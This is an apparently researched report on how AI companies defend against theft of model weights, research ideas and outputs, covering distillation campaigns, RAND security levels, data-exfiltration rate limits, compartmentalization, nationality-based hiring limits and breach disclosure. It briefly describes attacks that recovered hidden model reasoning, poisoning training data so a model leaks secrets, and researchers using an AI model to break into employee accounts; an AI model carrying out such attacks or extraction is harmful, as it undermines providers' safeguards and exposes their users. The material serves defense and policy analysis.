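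Hiding a model's reasoning burdens customers less, although it makes answers harder to check. Companies also have to keep repairing the protections. In August 2026, independent researchers reported that they had recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models. They said the attacks stopped working after they warned the companies. In OpenAI's tests, automated attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. In a campaign of 16,000 requests, the size of July's, those rates would mean about 8,640 successes against the first model and 32 against the second, if each request counted as a separate attempt. OpenAI designed both the defenses and the test, so outside attackers may do better.

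A small drawback of the new protections is that if a customer rewrites an earlier message in a conversation with GPT-6.2, the system discards the reasoning that came after it.

Sharing clues between companies helps because distillers spread their requests across several providers. OpenAI sent its findings about the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and to government channels. But SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not say who should organise wider sharing or what legal protection the companies would have. Sharing could also harm customers, because a provider that wrongly identifies a customer as a distiller could get them blocked elsewhere.

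### Where the sponsor matters

Most of these defenses work the same way whoever is paying for the accounts. Anthropic could ban MiniMax's accounts without knowing whether any official had approved of them, and a model can refuse to reveal its reasoning whether a company or a spy is asking.

Identity checks are the main exception. A developer that buys access from resellers depends on false or borrowed identities, but a government could issue genuine documents in invented names or set up real companies abroad. Both would pass checks that catch most fraud. A provider that expects this would have to rely more on how accounts are used than on the identities registered to them.

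A state might also send far fewer requests than a developer building a general-purpose product, who wants many skills and may send millions. An intelligence service that wanted one skill, such as finding flaws in a particular kind of software, might need only a few thousand good examples and could collect them slowly. A detection system built to find industrial-scale campaigns could miss such a small one. The companies' public reports describe the large campaigns, so they don't help much in judging whether small ones exist.

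The sponsor also affects how long the copying continues. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in a week, and that the pace rose markedly over the summer of 2026. A company copying a model will stop replacing its accounts once the answers cost more than they are worth to it. A government that wanted the capability for its own use could keep paying, or turn to stealing the weights.

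## Protecting model weights under each threat model

Few people need to read model weights, unlike the code and drawings that engineers took in the earlier cases. Researchers usually need to run a model, test it or train it further, and software can let them do that without showing them the weights. A company can therefore keep the weights from nearly everyone, including an engineer with a job offer elsewhere, a criminal using an employee's password and someone working for a foreign government.

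### Controls that work against any thief

The simplest control is to keep fewer copies, because a thief who finds a poorly protected copy can ignore the defenses around the main one. At SL2, RAND expects companies to keep weights only on servers and to prevent stray copies or search for them. At SL3, it expects them to keep weights in a few central locations where employees cannot freely make another copy. Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops, so at least part of the industry had not met SL2.

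RAND also limits how many people can access the weights. At SL3, up to 100 people can run their own code on them through a channel that restricts output, 50 can work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 can copy them. Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. If each person with access had a one in a thousand chance of agreeing to steal the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one agrees would be about 10 per cent with 100 people and 2 per cent with 20. An intelligence service would improve its odds by choosing whom to approach, but a smaller group would give it fewer people to choose from.

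People with access don't need to see the weights. RAND describes three ways to arrange this at SL3. A company can limit people to a few simple, approved functions, such as sending text in and getting text back. It can let researchers run any code they like in a secure environment, as long as very little data leaves it. Or it can give them a room with an isolated network, where they work freely but cannot bring in phones or storage devices. Many current practices, including the use of popular tools for debugging models and studying their internal workings, fit none of these arrangements. Researchers would have to give up those tools or rebuild them.

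Two-person approval stops a single dishonest engineer or an intruder who controls one account. At SL3, it applies to any change to the code that guards the weights, and copying the full weights also requires a senior executive's consent. Two-person approval does not stop two colleagues who conspire or an intruder who controls two accounts. At SL4, RAND therefore adds a wait of at least 24 hours before a change takes effect, so that nobody can push a change through while the rest of the team is asleep.

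### How long two terabytes take to leave

Limiting the rate of outgoing data slows the theft of model weights because the weights are so large. Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying them out would take about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit a second, but about 185 days at 1 megabit a second.

A less precise copy of the weights, or only part of them, could still be useful, so RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs to take at most a tenth of the weights' actual size. RAND's example of a limit for SL4 is also much stricter than 1 megabit a second, allowing only 5 per cent of the weights' size to leave in a year.

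| Limit on outgoing data | Time for all 2 terabytes | Time for a useful copy a tenth of the size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 18.5 days |
| 5 per cent of the weights a year (about 25 kilobits a second) | 20 years | 2 years |

Even the megabit limit helps a great deal against an employee in a hurry. Someone who starts copying on the day she gives two weeks' notice would leave with less than 8 per cent of the file. The limit helps less against a patient employee, such as Linwei Ding, who uploaded Google's documents over about a year.

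An intelligence service can also wait the 185 days it would take to copy the weights at 1 megabit a second, but it would have to hide the transfer the whole time, and the company might release a better model before the copying finished. At that speed, the company still depends on noticing the theft. If only 5 per cent of the weights could leave each year, they would probably be out of date before a thief had enough of them, even if nobody noticed.

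The limit on data taken out has to apply to all accounts combined. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each take out 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. At that rate, one researcher would need 167 years to remove 2 terabytes of weights. Someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need 40 months, or four months for a copy a tenth of the size. A lone employee is very unlikely to control 50 accounts, but a state's hackers might.

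If the limit is a software setting, an insider with administrator access can raise it from 1 megabit to 1 gigabit a second and cut the time needed to steal the weights from six months to an afternoon. At SL4, RAND therefore wants the limit built into the hardware, for example with cables that cannot carry more, so that an insider would have to replace equipment in a guarded room to raise it. But the company sometimes has to move a full copy of the weights, for instance to a new data centre, and whoever can authorise that transfer can bypass the limit. The company should guard the power to authorise these transfers as carefully as it guards the weights.

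The experts argued heatedly about how much these limits would hinder legitimate work. Some told RAND that the limits barely affect it, and others that they would severely harm it. Both could be right about different systems. If a token is about four bytes, 1 megabit a second carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 customers each receiving 50 tokens a second. That would suit a research team. Under a limit of 5 per cent a year, each protected installation could serve about 16 customers at once, which would not sustain a public chatbot.

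### Watching the people who have access

Access controls do little against an employee who misuses access she legitimately has. At SL3, staff review a sample of all sensitive actions, software monitors for unusual traffic, and permissions lapse unless someone renews them. RAND wants employees to know about the monitoring because that knowledge may deter theft. RAND also cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40 per cent of those cases, people had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest, though the figure doesn't show how many innocent people also worried their colleagues.

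Monitoring works best when theft looks different from normal work. Any of the 20 people allowed to copy weights could make an extra copy that looks routine in the logs, so the second approver matters more for them. Some companies may also want to plant a fake copy of the weights that raises an alarm when someone opens it, though RAND reports that many experts think such decoys are ineffective. Decoys seem more likely to fool an outsider exploring the network than an engineer who knows where the real weights are.

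Conflict-of-interest checks are meant to reveal reasons to steal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people in sensitive posts report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs, and that those with closer access also report their travel. A check on outside work could have exposed Ding's company in China. However, someone paid by a foreign government will not report that contact, so these checks are mainly useful against opportunists, whose companies and investors tend to leave public traces.

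If the other controls work, exit procedures can be simpler for weights than for documents, because a departing engineer has no weights on her laptop to return. The company still has to cancel her access, replace any keys she knew, and check which copies and exceptions she recently approved. She will also remember how the defenses work. Thiergart and colleagues add restrictions that continue after employment ends for the people closest to the weights.

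Privacy law may prevent companies from monitoring staff as closely as they would like. Thiergart and colleagues list the laws in California and Illinois among their unresolved problems.

### What planning against a state adds

A company planning for theft by a state also has to consider the eight attack methods, out of 38, that RAND judged likely infeasible for anyone below OC4. RAND's lowest score covers any chance of success up to 20 per cent, so less capable attackers might still succeed with these methods.

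Two of the eight methods work through people. A state can train someone and get them hired at the company, or use an innocent-looking investment or partnership to pressure the company later. RAND estimated that each of these two methods had a 40 to 60 per cent chance of success for OC4 and above 80 per cent for OC5. The other six methods are technical, physical or supply-chain attacks.

Bribery is not among the eight, although many people associate it with espionage. RAND estimated that bribery and extortion each have a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success at OC3, the same as at OC4. A company planning only against criminals and its own staff should therefore already expect bribery, the method used in the Saudi operation at Twitter.

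The count of eight out of 38 also understates the difference a state makes, because states can combine methods and are better at many of those that other attackers can also use. For example, an attacker at OC3 has a 20 to 40 per cent chance of getting access with the cooperation of a company's own leaders, while an attacker at OC5 has a chance above 80 per cent.

The extra defenses at SL4 start with isolating the weights on machines that do nothing else. The few outside connections pass through simple, specialised hardware. This is meant to protect against attackers who know of many software flaws that defenders haven't found, because they cannot exploit flaws in software the machines don't run. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot isolate the weights this well, so companies may need custom facilities.

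Checks on hardware and suppliers guard against weaknesses that someone built into equipment before the company bought it. At SL4 the company audits the hardware it uses, though in 2024 RAND considered network cards and AI chips a particularly large gap. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed on the value of confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area. The versions then available for AI chips did not protect against physical attack, and according to Thiergart and colleagues, commercial chips still didn't in 2026.

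Working electronics also give off faint radio and power-line signals that can reveal data. Separate rooms and distance from windows reduce the risk at SL4, and SL5 requires much stronger protection. An employee who can use the weights would have no reason to collect such signals, so a company worried only about insiders can omit these protections.

Government help becomes important at SL5. A government can recommend trustworthy suppliers, give counterintelligence support to senior staff, and check people against records that a private employer cannot lawfully see.

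| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the weights are | A few central locations, on dedicated machines | Physically separate installations with a few defined connections | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights |
| Outgoing data | Under 1% of the weights a year, if researchers can run any code | About 5% a year over all network connections | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, by any route |
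| Approval | Two people for sensitive code | A 24-hour wait as well | Nobody uses the system alone |
| Hardware | From reputable suppliers | Audited | Made in-house or recommended by a highly reliable source |
| Staff | Background checks for all, and screening every six months for those with access | A programme like the one for American nuclear weapons staff | Physical protection and counterintelligence support |
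| Security team | 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger | About 100 people | No separate figure |
| Independent layers of defense | Two | Four | Eight |

The limits on outgoing data don't get steadily stricter at higher security levels. For a 2-terabyte model, the SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month adds up to 30 per cent of the weights in a year, six times the SL4 allowance. But the SL5 limit includes disks that people carry out of the building, and several people have to review each removal. A company with a model of that size should still set a lower limit.

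The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed widely on the top levels. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The most controversial measures were those that would slow down work.

### The draft standard for SL5

The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed public attempt to turn SL5 into requirements. They wrote it for a company whose AI is close to automating AI research. They want companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but they and their employers do not necessarily endorse all of it.

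In this design, research takes place on a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains smaller "weight enclaves", the only places where anyone can train a model, run it or examine its weights. A hardware limit on each enclave's outgoing data is meant to hold even if an intruder defeats every other defense undetected. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how strict the limit should be, and they note that it works only while a model is much larger than the output people need from it.

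The buildings follow American rules for facilities that hold secret intelligence. They have interlocking doors, no wireless devices, and windows only where safety codes require them. Shielding around the racks weakens escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. At least two authorised people must be present at all times.

The draft's rules could slow research considerably. Programmers often write a few lines, run them and see what happens, but the draft bans this inside an enclave, where all code must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it runs. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights can move faster elsewhere on the network. Data from outside has to wait for screening, although Thiergart and colleagues say current methods cannot reliably detect material that a sophisticated attacker has planted to corrupt a model.

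Training a model across several sites would be harder still. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and any transfer above the limit has to be made on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could exchange training updates by disk once a day. They accept that such training may be impossible under their rules.

Thiergart warned in 2025 that companies would struggle to move their engineers to data centres in the desert. The draft allows secure offices in cities such as San Francisco, with encrypted links to the data centre. Each link uses two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. However, Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state, so the links that let engineers work in cities may be the design's weak point.

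Suitable chips may not exist in time. Some of the protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor in the host computer, whereas the draft requires the AI chip to protect itself even if an attacker controls the host. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so AI companies have to ask for them while a chip is still being designed.

Certification is another weakness, because a company's own security chief would approve its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance that gives. An executive will find it hard to reject a building on which the company has spent billions, so outside inspection would be more convincing.

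### Data centres that only run finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) avoids many of these problems by describing SL5 facilities that only run finished models and do no training or research. Each system is divided into strictly separated parts, with devices between them that let data flow in only one direction. Engineers use mathematical proofs to check that the most important components behave as intended, and they leave out every feature the facility does not need.

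In return, users must accept a facility with limited connections and fixed software that few people can enter. RAND recommends this kind of facility for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that updates its public chatbot every few weeks would find it very hard to use.

RAND says such data centres can be built today with proven technology. It also urges governments and companies to begin detailed design and prototyping, so its claim is about the components rather than experience with a working facility. Anthropic's prototypes of isolated networks are an early step towards such facilities.

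In 2024 RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and said that companies could not use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. The 2026 design is consistent with this because it gives up most of the connectivity that made the problem hard. It also partly answers Thiergart's 2025 question of whether companies could keep serving models at all under SL5. They may be able to serve a few selected users, but it is still unknown whether they could train a frontier model at that level and stay competitive.

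Even a finished SL5 facility would be hard to evaluate because no hired team could imitate the operations it is meant to stop. If the defenses failed, the company might not find out for years. Thiergart thought in 2025 that the effort was about three years late, but that companies could still make theft much more expensive.

RAND generally advises companies to finish one security level before paying for the next, but it makes an exception for those that need several levels within a few years. It advises these companies to start on the advanced measures with the longest lead times while they are still completing the basic ones.

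## Protecting research ideas, and deciding whom to hire

Limits on outgoing data make model weights slow to steal, but they do almost nothing to protect a research idea. If a limit made a full set of weights take 20 years to send out, a page of notes on how to train a better model would still take only about a second, and an engineer who had memorised the page wouldn't need the network.

A valuable idea can be as easy to steal as a minor one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. An idea may also exist as code, in a document and in several people's memories, so locking up the code protects only one copy. When those people leave the company, they may not know which of the things they remember are secret.

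### What RAND's experts worried about

For their study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. The specialists rated methods of theft against the five levels of attacker used in RAND's study of model weights. The final list has 44 methods, including all 38 from the RAND study. Five of the six new methods need little or no hacking: learning secrets from a former employee, drawing them out of someone in friendly conversation, watching or listening from outside a building, planting a recorder inside it, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The sixth is tampering with a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

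The experts' biggest concern was human intelligence, which usually means spying through people. RAND's category includes bribery, seduction and planted job candidates, but also former employees and staff who say too much at a conference. The ranking therefore doesn't show that the experts expected spies to do more damage than careless or ambitious employees.

They also rated several methods as feasible even for the amateurs at OC1. These include using exposed passwords, finding badly configured systems, tricking staff, tampering with open-source software and exploiting what former employees know. Such methods work mainly because the victim makes mistakes. Reading over someone's shoulder also takes little effort. In tests at 46 companies in 2016, which RAND cites, authorised hackers succeeded in 91 per cent of their attempts to obtain sensitive information just by looking. A company has to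 deal with these weaknesses whether it expects a spy, a rival or an amateur.

The study is more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for estimating how often it does. Only one of the 20 experts specialised in AI research, so the group may have known more about security than about how much strict rules would hinder researchers. The methods are also hard to check. RAND describes the ratings in one chapter as yes-or-no answers that it converted to a five-point scale, and in another as scores from 1 to 5. It refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartmentalization and contains no scores.

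The ratings may also be out of date, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published them in July 2026, 14 months after the workshop. That same month, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reach some of the company's internal systems, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Small groups may now be able to do more than the experts assumed.

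### Splitting an idea between teams

RAND organises its defenses around compartmentalization, giving each person only the information their work needs. It illustrates this with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a great deal of computing power. Dr. Chen, a researcher on the data team, wants to know how well the recipe works with different mixes of data.

At a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL1 the network is better protected, but any employee who can log in can still open the recipe. At ISL2 Chen's manager asks the training team, whose leader sends only a summary because Chen doesn't need the rest. At ISL3 each team's work has a codename, and the summary goes through a logged channel that raises an alert the first time anyone uses it. At ISL4 two people must approve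 the transfer, and the company marks Chen's copy so it can trace a leak to her. At ISL5 Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe, and two people hand her the summary on a storage device.

Each level includes the measures below it, as well as the matching protections for weights. The table shows what each adds for research ideas.

| Level | Who can see an idea | Checks on staff | Travel, devices and remote work |
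| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISL1 | Any employee with a login | Confidentiality agreements that cover research ideas | Nothing specific to ideas |
| ISL2 | Teams that need it, as managers judge | Security training and a formal exit procedure | Central management of phones and laptops |
| ISL3 | People on a compartment's list, which software enforces | Background screening for relevant jobs, spot checks, monitoring for unusual behaviour | No personal devices or USB drives |
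| ISL4 | As ISL3, with separate encryption keys and two-person access for the most sensitive ideas | Disclosure of relationships, compulsory holidays, searches on leaving secure areas | Approval for foreign travel, and remote work only from approved fixed locations |
| ISL5 | People who work in one sealed compartment and no other | Security clearance or an equivalent | No remote work, possible travel bans, perhaps housing on site |

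A company can protect its weights and ideas at different levels, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for ideas. That may be sensible if it thinks thieves mainly want the weights.

Splitting an idea among employees can make it much less likely that the whole idea leaks. To use invented numbers, suppose 1,000 employees know a recipe, and each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that it leaks that year is about 63 per cent. If the company divides the recipe into five parts and tells each part to a different 200 people, the chance that all five leak in the same year falls to about one in 5,000. But the chance that at least one part leaks is still about 63 per cent, and a rival may be missing only that part.

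The calculation assumes that people leak independently, but a determined thief collects the parts on purpose. Walter Liew allegedly did this with DuPont's pigment process, though it took him 15 years. A delay that long would protect an AI company, whose ideas lose their value much sooner. A well-funded intelligence service could probably work faster than Liew, but it would still have to recruit several people instead of one.

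Compartments also make research harder. RAND acknowledges that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which the rules at ISL5 would largely prevent. Most experts on both sides accepted that security was needed and that strict rules would disrupt research. They argued more about whether protecting a given company's ideas was worth the disruption than about whether strict measures work.

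AI tools can also undo the separation. A coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase might suggest one team's secret method to an engineer on another. At ISL4, RAND would ban the use of assistants that run on another company's servers for work on sensitive ideas, but a company's own assistant would still need the same access limits as the person using it.

### Leavers, recruits and planted employees

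Someone who leaves for a better job mostly has to get past the measures at ISL2 and ISL3. The company cancels her access, recovers its devices and reminds her of her confidentiality agreement. By ISL3 it has also banned USB drives and uses software to detect unusual file access. These measures protect documents and code, but she still has what she remembers. The agreement may discourage her from using it, at least while a court can enforce the agreement against her. Otherwise, the company can limit what she takes with her only by limiting what she learns on the job.

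An employee recruited by a foreign government usually stays in her job, so exit checks do little to stop her. Several measures at ISL4 suit this case better. Staff must disclose relationships that could be used to pressure them, and those with access to sensitive ideas need approval to travel abroad. A travel rule like this might have led GE to ask about its engineer's trip to China before he met Yanjun Xu. During compulsory holidays, a colleague takes over the absent employee's work and may notice something odd. The company can also give each team a slightly different version of a document, so that it can trace any copy that turns up elsewhere.

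A planted employee is harder to find, because an intelligence service can prepare someone with good qualifications and a clean record. RAND thinks they would still be hard to detect at ISL4, and relies on compartments to limit each of them to one area of research. The clearances at ISL5 are a more direct defense, though RAND calls them imperfect too.

### What AI companies do now

OpenAI's training sessions already cover many of these risks. Mint reported that staff learn someone might offer them money, eavesdrop on them in a café or try to seduce them. In one story from the training, spies send a blond woman with Champagne to an American diplomat's hotel room in Russia. When he turns her away, they try a red-haired woman and then a young man. The company also asks staff to use privacy screens on public transport and often repeats its advice on Slack. Anthropic and Google have given their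 employees similar warnings.

Training like this is an inexpensive ISL2 measure. It should help most with employees who would talk carelessly to a stranger, and may help someone recognise an attempt to recruit them. It won't change the mind of an employee who already wants to sell what she knows.

By July 2025, OpenAI also had a policy of "information tenting", which reduced the number of people with access to new algorithms and products and restricted where they could discuss them. Wilkins relays this from the *Financial Times* in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, and adds that OpenAI installed fingerprint scanners and began requiring approval before its computers could connect to outside systems.

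These restrictions did not cover everything. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may have deterred some thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. The Hacktron researchers reached it in July 2026. OpenAI says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main one contains neither its model weights nor critical details of its models.

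Staff chat is another weak point. A hacker stole details of GPT-4 from OpenAI in 2023, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels that all staff could read, but that is reassuring only if nobody discusses valuable ideas there. In October 2026 the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had reached Slack channels where Anthropic's employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records.

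AI companies have partly chosen this openness. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep an open research culture to attract staff and encourage breakthroughs. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. OpenAI has since accepted some loss of speed. In August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to a person familiar with the matter. That gives a rough idea of the effort, but nobody has published a measurement of how much the new restrictions slow research.

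### Limits on nationality

Many companies would sooner accept more training and tighter access than limits on whom they can hire. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Jacob Coxon, who believes China already has spies at both companies, wants mandatory background checks and possibly hiring rules like those for aerospace defense contractors. Google and OpenAI had increased their screening of staff and recruits by 2024, according to Euro2day's *Σκανάρει υπαλλήλους η Silicon Valley, φόβοι για κατασκοπεία από Κίνα*, which relays the *Financial Times*.

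The case for nationality limits is that vetting can't predict future pressure. An engineer may be honest when a company hires her but yield years later, when an intelligence officer visits her parents. In January 2026 eleven US senators made a similar argument when they called for a ban on Chinese citizens at America's national laboratories. They said that China's security laws and its pressure on citizens abroad made vetting insufficient (New Kerala, *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs*, 2026). It is disputed whether those laws apply outside China, but intelligence officers can threaten relatives either way.

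Supporters of limits can also point to ISL5, where RAND would have companies restrict some ideas to people within one country's clearance system, such as cleared Americans, and not routinely share them with foreign staff. But RAND proposes this only for particular ideas that a company wants to protect against the most determined states, not as a rule for all hiring.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed a much broader limit, requiring a licence before any foreign person, including one in the United States, could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't tell its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the rule on 30 June. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an extract from a Just Security article, officials had earlier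 considered barring foreign staff at American AI companies from working on frontier models, but the industry objected.

A lasting ban would remove a large share of the researchers on whom American AI depends. Of the top AI researchers in the United States, 38 per cent came from China and 37 per cent from the United States, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*, which cites MacroPolo. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) counted researchers whose papers NeurIPS, a leading conference, had accepted in 2022, and defined origin by where they took their first degree. It included people at universities as well as companies, so the 38 per cent figure does not describe the staff of American AI laboratories, although Antena 3 presents it that way. Some of the 38 per cent may now be American citizens, and the shares may have changed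 since 2022.

Excluding these researchers could also help the rivals it is meant to hold back. The Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy organisation, argues that this can happen with government grants, because a scientist turned down for her affiliations still has her idea and now has a reason to seek money elsewhere. An AI researcher who loses her job because of her passport would have the same reason, and would also know a lot about her former employer's methods.

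Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also generally forbids American employers to discriminate by national origin, except in jobs that carry national-security requirements under a statute or presidential order. A company that turned away Chinese applicants on its own initiative would therefore risk a lawsuit. To do so legally, it would probably need the government to impose the restriction first.

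A filter for Chinese nationality would also have let through Ahmad Abouammo, Anthony Levandowski and Abdulrahman Alfozan, who denies the charge against him.

### What suspicion did to scientists

The China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, is the closest precedent for treating a whole group of researchers as a risk. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) report in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that many of the high-profile cases against Chinese researchers in those years collapsed. They cite a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, in which 42 per cent said they felt racially profiled by the American government.

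Most top Chinese AI researchers in the United States stayed anyway. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 researchers with first degrees from China who worked at American institutions in 2019 and published at that year's NeurIPS conference. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. That is close to the historical rate, as about 90 per cent of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for doctorates remained long term.

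They don't show that the programme was harmless either. Sheehan and Zhuang did not try to separate its effects from those of visa delays and pandemic travel rules, and their sample leaves out anyone who decided not to come. Nearly 70 per cent of researchers with Chinese first degrees stayed in China in 2025, a much larger share than in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Either better jobs in China or fear of suspicion in America could explain this.

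A few departures can also matter a great deal. One of the ten who went to China was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then founded Moonshot AI, one of the companies that Anthropic and OpenAI accuse of distillation. Someone who favours limits could say that America trained a competitor, while an opponent could answer that America would have been better off if he had stayed.

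### Screening by access and behaviour

A company can instead vet people based on their access, outside interests and behaviour. Someone who knows a whole training recipe would face closer checks than someone who designs the company's website, regardless of where either was born. The behaviour in the known cases was often visible. Ding had a company in China, Levandowski downloaded thousands of files, and Abouammo looked up private accounts that criticised the Saudi government.

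In another invented example, 1,000 people at a company have access to sensitive ideas, and 380 of them are Chinese nationals. Four of the 1,000 are working for foreign governments, three of them Chinese nationals. A ban on Chinese nationals would remove those three and 377 innocent colleagues. A screening programme that flags half the agents and 5 per cent of everyone else would flag two agents and about 50 innocent people. The company could question those people or move them to less sensitive work, and most could keep their jobs.

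The ban catches one more agent in this example, which might seem worthwhile to someone who thinks a single theft could be catastrophic. But the advantage may not last, because China could recruit people of other nationalities, as it has in some of the incidents CSIS lists. The ban would also leave the company without more than a third of the people who produce its ideas.

Screening by behaviour also has problems. Aviv Nahum, who runs a start-up that sells software for detecting insider threats, told the *Wall Street Journal* that companies tend to verify someone's identity and then trust them, so they can miss a threat that develops later. He is probably right, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. Continuous monitoring might catch such threats, but it also tells a company a lot about its staff's private lives. If the company treats every visit to family in China as a warning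 sign, it will in effect be screening by nationality. It should apply the same rules to a researcher with an undisclosed job offer from a rival in California.

A company may want the few people who know its most valuable ideas to undergo checks that it can't carry out itself. A presidential memorandum from June 2026 directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies, and lists help with vetting staff as one possible form of support. Such checks could let trusted foreign researchers keep working on sensitive projects, but the company would still need compartments. Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, whom RAND cites as examples of recruited insiders, were Americans with security clearances who spied for years, Montes for Cuba and Hanssen for Russia.

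## Whom to tell after a theft, and when

In 2023, a hacker stole technical details from an online forum for OpenAI employees but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but not the public or law enforcement, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024). Outsiders learned of the breach about fifteen months later, when the *New York Times* published an account from two people familiar with it.

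Those people said executives did not disclose the theft publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. Executives did not call the authorities, they said, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and so no threat to national security. In its statement, OpenAI did not dispute this account and said only that it had told its board and employees and had fixed the underlying problem.

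OpenAI therefore decided whether to tell the government about the theft based on a guess about who sponsored it. The guess may have been right, but OpenAI made it without asking the FBI, which can compare an intrusion with those at other organizations. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that some employees thought the hacker's identity mattered less than the weakness the breach had exposed, since a state's hackers could use it next. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said OpenAI fired him after he took such concerns to the board. OpenAI denied that this was the reason.

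### Watching a spy or suing a thief

A company that suspects an intelligence service of theft has good reason to tell counterintelligence officials early and say little to anyone else. An intelligence officer who thinks he is undetected may keep asking for things, which shows investigators what his service wants and who else is helping. If GE had announced what it knew about Yanjun Xu, he would probably have stayed in China instead of travelling to Belgium, where police arrested him.

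When a departing employee takes files, delay mostly helps the thief, because each week gives a new employer more time to build on them. A judge can order people to stop using the files or hand over their devices. Apple got OpenAI to agree to both about three months after Apple sued. A prompt warning to the new employer also makes it harder for that employer to claim later that it didn't know about the theft. xAI's suit failed partly because xAI could not show that OpenAI had induced an engineer to take secrets. Publicity may also deter other employees if it convinces them that the company checks its logs.

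The two sets of advice conflict when the company doesn't yet know whether the thief is a spy, as is usual in the first few days. A spy would learn from a lawsuit that the company has found him, and might learn how, but if the company stays silent, an ambitious engineer can settle into a new job with the files. Waiting is the easier mistake to correct, because the company can still sue an ordinary thief a few days later but can't undo a disclosure to a spy. That favours calling the FBI privately first and suing soon afterwards.

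A short delay before announcing a theft can help investigators gather important evidence. Some of the footage that prosecutors cite against Abdulrahman Alfozan, who denies the charge, dates from five days after staff found the recorder in OpenAI's conference room. Whoever planted the recorder would probably not have come back for it if the discovery had already been announced.

How long a company can safely watch a thief before stepping in depends on what the thief is taking. If outgoing data is limited to 1 megabit a second, the thief can take about 4 per cent of a 2-terabyte model in a week, or 38 per cent of a useful copy a tenth of that size. At 1 gigabit a second, the thief can take the whole model in an afternoon, so the company has to stop the transfer at once, even if that alerts the thief. A research idea has usually been stolen before anyone notices. Watching then risks only the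 next idea, which the company may be able to keep from the suspect without explaining why.

### Why companies keep quiet

Many companies would rather tell nobody. Business customers who learn that a supplier has lost its own secrets will wonder whether their data is safe with it, and investors may wonder what the company is worth if a rival has its methods. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after Jensen Huang resigned, according to Lau and colleagues. Directors elsewhere will have noticed that figure, though it does not measure the cost of admitting a theft, because investors were reacting to the loss of a chief executive as well as to the spying claims.

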